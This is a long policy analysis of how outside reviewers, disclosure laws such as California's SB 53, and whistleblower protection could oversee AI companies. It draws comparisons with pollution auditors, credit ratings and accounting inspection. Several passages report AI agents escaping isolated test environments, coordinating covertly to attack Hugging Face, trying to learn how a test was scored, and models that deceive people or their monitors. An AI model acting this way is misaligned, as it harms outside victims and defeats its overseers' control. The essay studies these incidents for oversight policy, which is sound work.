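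One advantage AI companies have in policing themselves is that there are very few of them. King and Lenox give small numbers as one reason INPO worked better than Responsible Care, and the leading AI companies are fewer than the nuclear operators were. But they also mention that regulation limited competition between those operators. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices the state approved, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another how to run a safer plant. AI companies compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson may show a rival how a company trains its models.

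Whether AI companies face **shared consequences** is still uncertain. They seem to share a reputation, and Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts, a description that fits AI well. But customers could also switch to a rival, as some airlines could choose Airbus. Researchers could measure this with Barnett and King's method, by checking how the share prices of Anthropic and Google's parent company change after an incident at OpenAI. The companies have a reason to police each other if those shares fall, but a voluntary body will probably be weak if they rise.

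The chemical industry's record also suggests that such a body would best handle dangers that hurt its own members. Theft of a model's weights hurts the company that owns them, so an industry body could probably improve security, much as Responsible Care seems to have reduced explosions. Members have less to gain from preventing harm that falls mainly on others, such as fraud by people who use their models. A body that succeeds in protecting its members could therefore earn undeserved trust in its ability to protect the public.

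Failures inside AI companies are hard for outsiders to see, which is a serious weakness. King and Lenox could show that the chemical industry's code was not working only because the government had collected comparable figures from every plant for ten years, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI companies publish no equivalent figures on how often their models break out of test environments or deceive the people monitoring them. A dangerous behaviour that a model hides during training is more like the corrosion at Davis-Besse than a plane crash, because the danger can grow for a long time before anyone outside has a reason to look.

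**Public backing** exists in part. European regulators have some of the necessary powers, but no US federal agency has a standing role like the NRC's, with the legal power to stop a frontier model that an industry body reports is unsafe. The companies' planned Standards Authority would start without government oversight, the part of the nuclear system that closed Peach Bottom. A duty to report serious findings to a public agency would provide some of that oversight. The agency would also need its own inspectors, since at Davis-Besse and Boeing the government had the power to act but relied too heavily on what the companies told it.

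## Whether outside reviewers stay independent of those they review

Outside reviewers are not the company's employees, as Boeing's in-house certifiers were, but they may still need something from the company. A company can influence a review if it

- chooses the reviewer, because lenient reviewers will then get more work;
- pays the reviewer, who loses income if an honest report ends the contract;
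- controls access, because it can answer criticism by offering less time, fewer records or no access to the next model;
- controls publication, because the public may then see only the favourable findings;
- might later hire the reviewer, who then has a reason to avoid offending it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing firm earns $1 million a year in profit from reviewing an AI company and normally expects to keep the contract for five more years. A critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, so publishing one would cost the firm an expected $2 million. If an inspector rechecks one review in five and always recognises a false one, the penalty for a false report must exceed $10 million to deter the firm.

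Let B be the value of the reviewer's future business with the company, l the added chance of losing it after a critical report, q the chance that a recheck exposes a false report, and P the penalty for one. A reviewer who cares only about money will be honest if qP > lB. A government can raise q or P. It can also reduce l to zero by giving the company no say in who reviews it, and then even a small penalty is enough. An experiment in India changed both sides of this inequality at once.

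### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Some paid as little as $200 to $300 for a report, less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

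Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the Board's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

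- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of proper measurements. Plants under the old arrangement reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
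- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. About 29 per cent of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed a pollutant to be within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59 per cent of the rechecks exceeded it. They put 73 per cent of dust readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent of the rechecks fell in that range. Auditors may have favoured this range because a plant that barely complied seemed less suspicious than a very clean one.

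Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollutant was within its limit, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of rechecks.

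About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. A few plants with extreme readings also contributed a good deal to the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

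The Board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board warned of closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent when a plant was only slightly over the limit. As in the delayed-release example, better evidence was not enough on its own. Honest audits reduced pollution where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

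The experiment could not separate the effects of its four parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, so the bonuses probably had their own effect, but the researchers did not assign them at random. There is also good reason to think the parts work best together, because an auditor could keep a higher fee and go on inventing figures if there were no rechecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, and according to J-PAL it uses software to choose the auditors so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

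These results apply better to some AI reviews than to others. A second team can repeat a measurement of how often a model breaks out of a test environment, as the colleges did with the pollution readings. It is harder to recheck a judgement about whether the model would help a novice make a weapon, because nobody knows the correct answer. Many of Gujarat's auditors were also inventing figures, so the experiment is mainly evidence about how to reduce corruption. In the laboratory studies of auditors, people favoured their client even when researchers paid them to be accurate. Random assignment should still help with that bias, because it gives a reviewer less time to become attached to one client, but the Gujarat experiment cannot show how much.

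### Credit ratings and who pays for them

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The two largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before S&P made the change, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

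*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after rating agencies started charging bond issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. A close relationship could help an agency because a client may tell it more than an outsider could learn. AI reviewers face the same trade-off, since the company they might be reluctant to offend is also their best source of information.

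In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) measured the conflict of interest more directly by using loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. A downgrade then costs the agency's own client a known amount, which depends on the old and new ratings. Under the Walt Disney Company's 2005 loan, a downgrade from A+ to A added no interest, but a downgrade to A− could add about $225,000 a year.

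Herpfer and Maturana found that credit rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. An increase of one standard deviation in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or 26 per cent of the average chance. When agencies did downgrade these borrowers, they took longer to do so, and they were especially reluctant to downgrade clients who could bring them more business. The study compared the same loan at different times, so the result does not simply reflect which companies choose loans that cost more after a downgrade. The result also held when commodity prices collapsed, which borrowers could hardly have hidden from the agencies.

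The US government later reached large settlements with Moody's and S&P over the inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Both agencies renewed their commitment to accurate ratings, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the pattern weakened. This is evidence against relying on a reviewer's fear for its reputation. Supporters of AI audits often cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron, but the two rating agencies kept their place in the market after a much wider failure.

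The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem, because they charged higher interest when the agency's conflict was greater. Mutual funds and other investors who bought the loans later allowed for it much less. If readers of AI safety reports are similar, rival developers and specialist customers will know how far to trust a friendly review, but ordinary users will not.

### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

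Congress responded to Enron and other accounting scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their auditors under the Act, though independent directors must now make the choice. Three former chairmen of the SEC had supported a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt it. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and must publish a report on each inspection.

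There is fairly good evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits. Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States, but some of their governments did not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors who were not. Their clients also manipulated profits less. The two groups of auditors showed no observable difference before the inspections began.

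An inspector can lose its independence too. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, examines its latest inspection reports on Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. These firms audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the value of the US stock market. PCAOB inspectors check a sample of each firm's audits and record how many lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion.

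| Inspection year | Share of the four firms' inspected audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in the last year. Kramer estimates that the odds of the four firms' improvement arising by chance are about 1 in 14,000, and that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. Over roughly the same period the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The PCAOB's new chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC official who can rule on a firm's appeal against an inspection finding all used to work for Ernst & Young.

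Kramer acknowledges that any explanation is speculative. A calculation about chance cannot rule out that the firms improved or that the inspectors chose easier audits. But the PCAOB explained the previous year's improvement in a staff study, and this time it published the results without one. Audit firms can also challenge a draft report, and the law keeps those challenges secret. The public therefore cannot tell whether the inspectors found fewer problems or their superiors removed some of the findings.

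### The terms on which AI reviewers work

METR, a non-profit, has refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing power. It therefore depends less on money from those it reviews than a rating agency does, but it still needs the companies' permission for that access.

Access can also affect publication. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew on sensitive information from the company, and METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said this was not true of its other published reports. Because of the disclosure, readers can treat the report with more caution, but they can't learn from it whether METR would have written something different without the condition.

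Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, works closely with companies it evaluates. In 2025 it published research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. The same year it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had shown a strong tendency to deceive. Anthropic released a later version and included Apollo's advice in its report on the model. A reviewer that depends on access can therefore still give unwelcome advice, but in this case the decision to publish it was Anthropic's.

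In August 2026 METR published a brief independent investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. These findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, and an outsider could hardly have reached them without the company's records. But the public already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI had a strong reason to let somebody credible investigate. A later review found gaps in the company's monitoring of its agents.

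Taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes, so a company cannot threaten their income. But neither government gave its institute a legal right to demand access to models when setting it up, and both have relied on voluntary agreements. A company that disliked the British institute's work could offer less access next time, and the institute, which publishes only some of its findings, might not be free to explain what had changed.

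The US institute is part of the Commerce Department, so it must also consider the government's wishes. A government that wants its companies to win an international race has its own reason to prefer favourable reports on them. Public funding protects a reviewer from the company's influence but not from the government's, as the changes at the PCAOB suggest.

None of this shows that AI reviewers have softened their findings. Companies could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing every access request they refused, with the reason. If they mostly refused reviewers who had criticised them before, that would be a sign that access works as a reward.

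### Assigning and funding AI reviewers

The plan closest to the Gujarat reform comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee their work. It would collect fees from AI companies to pay for audits and decide which firm audits each company. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market, which matters because a clearinghouse cannot assign work impartially if only two or three firms can do it.

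The fee scheme's main weakness is that joining would be voluntary. Gujarat's plants had to accept the auditor they were assigned, and those that didn't submit an audit could be closed or have their water and electricity cut off. An AI company that expected a harsh audit could stay out. The most careful companies might then pay for the system while the riskiest avoided it. Congress could prevent this by making participation compulsory.

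Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a shared fund. Assessors would need good security and a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses. They would use approved methods, which could change with the technology. The plan cites the AI Safety Fund, the companies' joint fund for outside research, which a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed at first. Using a separate manager can also ease worries about competition law when rivals pool their money. The plan accepts that funding alone is not enough and calls for professional rules and checks, such as requiring two people to approve important decisions.

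*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by Dean Ball, takes nearly the opposite approach, letting developers choose whether to accept oversight from one of several private bodies authorised by the government. Developers that accepted would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball argues that nobody yet knows which approach is best and that competition would help find out.

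| | Who chooses the reviewer? | Can the company stay out? |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's original system | The plant, from certified auditors | No |
| The Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | No |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, from accredited auditors | Yes |
| Ball's private overseers | The developer, from authorised bodies | Yes |

Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which private bodies would win business by being lenient. Gujarat's original system shows the risk of relying on such safeguards. The state certified its auditors, limited how long they could serve one client and threatened to remove those who lied, yet nearly three in ten readings were falsely favourable. A government that lets developers choose their own overseers would need to recheck much of the overseers' work.

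Like Nguyen and colleagues, Ball would have overseers look beyond single releases. The overseers would examine the whole company, including its internal models and research practices.

### State audit laws

Three American states passed laws in 2026 that should create more work for outside auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff advised legislators on some of them.

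Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires an annual audit and sets rules on access to the results, how long to keep them and what to publish. Developers must also publish a safety framework and update it annually. The law therefore covers publication, which voluntary reviews leave largely to the company. But developers still hire their own auditors, so the auditors have the same reason to please the client as Gujarat's auditors and the rating agencies had. They may also check only procedures, as the chemical industry's auditors did.

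California passed two complementary laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. A register can keep out people with no relevant skill, and removal from it could become a serious penalty. But a qualified auditor could still be too lenient, and California would have to recheck some audits to find out.

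Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state might license AI auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider early in 2027.

These auditors will need standards to measure companies against. The Transparency Coalition describes the federal government's 2023 risk management framework as the only generally recognised one for AI, and it is voluntary. An accountant who approves false accounts has broken detailed rules that other accountants can read. Until AI has comparable standards, an auditor who approves a dangerous model can often defend the decision as a reasonable opinion, and a state will find it hard to punish anyone for it.

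### Limits on hiring

The chance of a job at a company may influence its reviewer even when somebody else pays for the review. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more favourably than other agencies did. They did not do this for the other companies they rated, so general optimism is unlikely to explain the difference.

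In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) found the opposite effect among analysts who rated complex financial products. Investment banks more often hired the accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate as their chance of moving to a bank increased. The two results are compatible because an analyst who hopes that some bank will eventually make an offer has a reason to build a reputation for good work, while one who already has a particular employer in mind has a reason to do that employer a favour.

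AI reviewers may be closer to the second position, because there are so few frontier companies. A complete ban on moving to industry would remove the useful incentive that Kempf found and discourage good people from becoming reviewers. Narrower rules would deal better with the problem that Cornaggia and colleagues found:

- A reviewer who starts discussing a job with a company could have to say so and stop reviewing it immediately.
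- Reviewers could have to wait a year before joining a company whose models they had recently examined.
- If a reviewer did join such a company, a colleague could re-examine the reviewer's recent work on it.

US law already has rules of this kind for finance. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm must generally give up a client for a year if someone from its audit team becomes the client's chief executive or a senior finance officer. Since 2010, if a client hires an analyst from a rating agency, the agency has had to review the analyst's recent ratings of that client.

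People also move from companies to the bodies that inspect them. Sarbanes-Oxley allows only two of the PCAOB's five board members to be accountants, but former Ernst & Young staff still held the senior posts that worry Kramer. A quota matters less than whether such people stay out of decisions about their former employer. Kramer notes that neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether the former Ernst & Young staff did so. A body that inspects AI companies could publish each recusal when it happens.

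### Scarce expertise, secrecy and cost

Random assignment works best when many reviewers can do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and trained chemists can measure dust about equally well. But only a few groups can examine a frontier model well, and they need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields should last longer than a year. An AI reviewer might stay with a company for two or three years, then move on before the relationship becomes too comfortable.

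Scarcity can help reviewers stay independent. If only five groups can do a credible review, a company that falls out with one can't easily find a replacement. The company still has some influence, though, if the reviewer has few other clients. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may care more about their reputation in a market with few firms, but note that this has not been enough to keep American auditing and credit ratings reliable.

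Companies have a better case when they object to assigned reviewers on grounds of secrecy. A reviewer with deep access to an unreleased model could leak its weights or reveal the company's methods to a rival that hires them next. A company should be able to reject a reviewer for a stated reason, such as poor security or work for a competitor, but someone else should judge whether the reason is good. Otherwise, companies could keep objecting until they had in effect chosen their own reviewers.

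Reviewers will also have to keep some findings private, but the dispute over the PCAOB shows how secrecy can protect the reviewers and their superiors as well as the public. Kramer suggests that directors and Congress ask whether the findings changed between the draft and published reports, and why. An AI inspector could publish the number of serious findings in each draft and in the final report without revealing what they were. If a draft had twelve and the final report had three, outsiders would at least know to ask about the other nine.

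Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly because people breathed and drank less pollution. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Reviewing a frontier model would cost far more, but the possible harm is also much larger. Suppose an independent review costs $10 million and delays a release by a week. A month's delay cost $200 million in the delayed-release example, so a week costs about $50 million. For a possible accident that would do $100 billion of harm, the review is worth its total cost of $60 million if it lowers the chance by more than 0.06 percentage points.

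Most of that cost comes from the delay rather than the reviewers' fees. A company could avoid much of the delay by giving reviewers access during training, so that they finish at about the same time as its own staff. Early access would also give reviewers more time with the model, but they would need a right to that access that did not depend on what they had written about the company's previous model.

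## Whether disclosure rules and whistleblower protection bring problems to light

Outsiders usually learn of a safety problem inside an AI company from the company itself or from a whistleblower. The company may disclose the problem by choice or because a rule requires it. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Governments have begun to legislate on both disclosure and whistleblowing. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

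### What companies must disclose, and to whom

SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days;
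- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

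The company may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the delayed-release example, the company was $150 million better off if it released early, so it would take 150 maximum penalties to cancel that gain. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million per violation, and late amendments made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential.

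New York cut its penalties too, lowering the maximum for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois copied most of its law from the other two states and added annual audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Its rules on frameworks and audits take effect in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

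The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter. Under the Code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 days for some other harms.

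| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

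A short deadline is useful only if the law counts the event as an incident, and California's definition failed its first big test.

### California's law in its first year

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman had said this was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models, in case they deceive people or sabotage safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

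OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

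OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant. But SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding, and if a promise is ambiguous, the company can usually interpret it in a way that means it complied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a more serious gap. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

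- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

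Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is possible but far from clear that the break-in qualified. The law excludes some tests from that category, but only those the developer designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

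California did not require OpenAI to report the hack, in which about 700 AI agents attacked another company. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own days later (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

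No one can tell from public records how well companies have complied with the rest of the law, because incident reports and assessments of internal models are exempt from California's public records act. The first official summary, due from 1 January 2027, will combine and anonymise the reports. There are so few frontier developers that even a small detail could identify one, so the summary may contain little more than a count.

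The state has no routine way to check compliance either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law gives the public "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance.

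California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November suggests how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The two figures may count incidents differently. If they are accurate and comparable, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents, and the public learned of the rest because the state could demand answers.

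California's suit against OpenAI alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. For unfair competition, the state wants $2,500 per violation from OpenAI and the same from its parent foundation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, although it might count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any resulting profits and change its practices, which could cost far more. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face break-in (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

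By then OpenAI had itself asked for a stricter law. In August, a year after lobbying against SB 53, it urged California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the change could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

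On 18 November the state published recommendations that go further than OpenAI's. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing during training as well as after release, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Until these become law, California will often learn of a near miss only if the company volunteers it or an employee reports it.

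### How OpenAI discouraged criticism

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing when he left in 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

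Vox reported the terms that May. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents giving OpenAI this power. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. It is not very reassuring that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, because the threat alone could have kept people from speaking out.

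In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were legal. The signatories asked companies to

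- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few specific accusations the signatories made. Kokotajlo gave The New York Times only one, a modest claim that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft's flat denial made the accusation look false, but the company later acknowledged that it had run a small test without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

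OpenAI told the Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

A dispute in January 2026 shows why a hotline may not be enough. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies the discrimination.

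Outsiders cannot tell whether an employee was removed for misconduct or for objecting to a launch. She may have done both, and a company that wants to remove a critic can look for misconduct to cite. Her colleagues may not know either, and some may keep quiet in case she was removed for objecting.

Under SB 53, if an employee proves that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the law protects reports about catastrophic risk or violations of SB 53, and an objection to sexual content or a warning about children would rarely concern either. The executive would probably have had to rely on other laws.

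SB 53 also leaves room for non-disparagement agreements. It bars companies from using contracts to stop covered staff from making protected reports to the authorities, but a company may still be able to stop them from criticising it in a newspaper.

### One warning under two legal tests

Suppose an engineer maintains the isolated environments where an AI company tests its models' hacking abilities. She notices a flaw in the service that fetches software for the models, and thinks a model could use it to reach the internet and break into another company. OpenAI's models escaped by a similar route in July. Her manager tells her to wait until after the next launch, so she considers telling the government.

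SB 53 gives its special protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would qualify, but an engineer who keeps servers running might not. Contractors would not qualify, because late amendments removed them from the bill.

Even if her job qualifies, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies here too. The real escape ended with access to five customer datasets at Hugging Face, so she would need grounds to think that the next escape could do far more damage, for example by disabling a hospital network.

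She has another option, which Sayidali and colleagues leave out when they criticise this threshold. SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reasonably believes the company has violated that law. If the company's published framework promises secure test environments and she knows they are not secure, she can report the broken promise even if the danger is small. This works only if the company made a clear promise.

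The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, uses a broader standard. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The engineer's report would be specific, because she could identify a particular flaw, what a model could do with it and the kind of victim. A court might still doubt that the danger was substantial if she expected the model only to steal the answers to a test.

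US law has applied nearly the same wording to government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues report that courts have not required a catastrophe. A vague belief that the company is moving too fast would probably fail both tests.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the engineer covered? | Only if managing these risks is part of her job | Yes, as an employee |
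| How large must the danger be? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, unless the company broke SB 53 | "Substantial and specific", with no set figure |
| Would it probably protect this warning? | Only if she can argue for a much larger disaster or point to a broken promise | Yes, if a court accepts that the break-in threatens public safety or national security |

SB 53 lets her go to the attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the company whose servers she thinks are at risk. EU whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger.

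Congress has not passed any of the federal proposals. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains protections. The defence bill gives the proposal its best chance of a vote because Congress passes one every year, but members were still negotiating this year's bill in early December. A federal law could also weaken protection if it overrode state laws with narrower protections.

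### Who exposes wrongdoing, and at what cost

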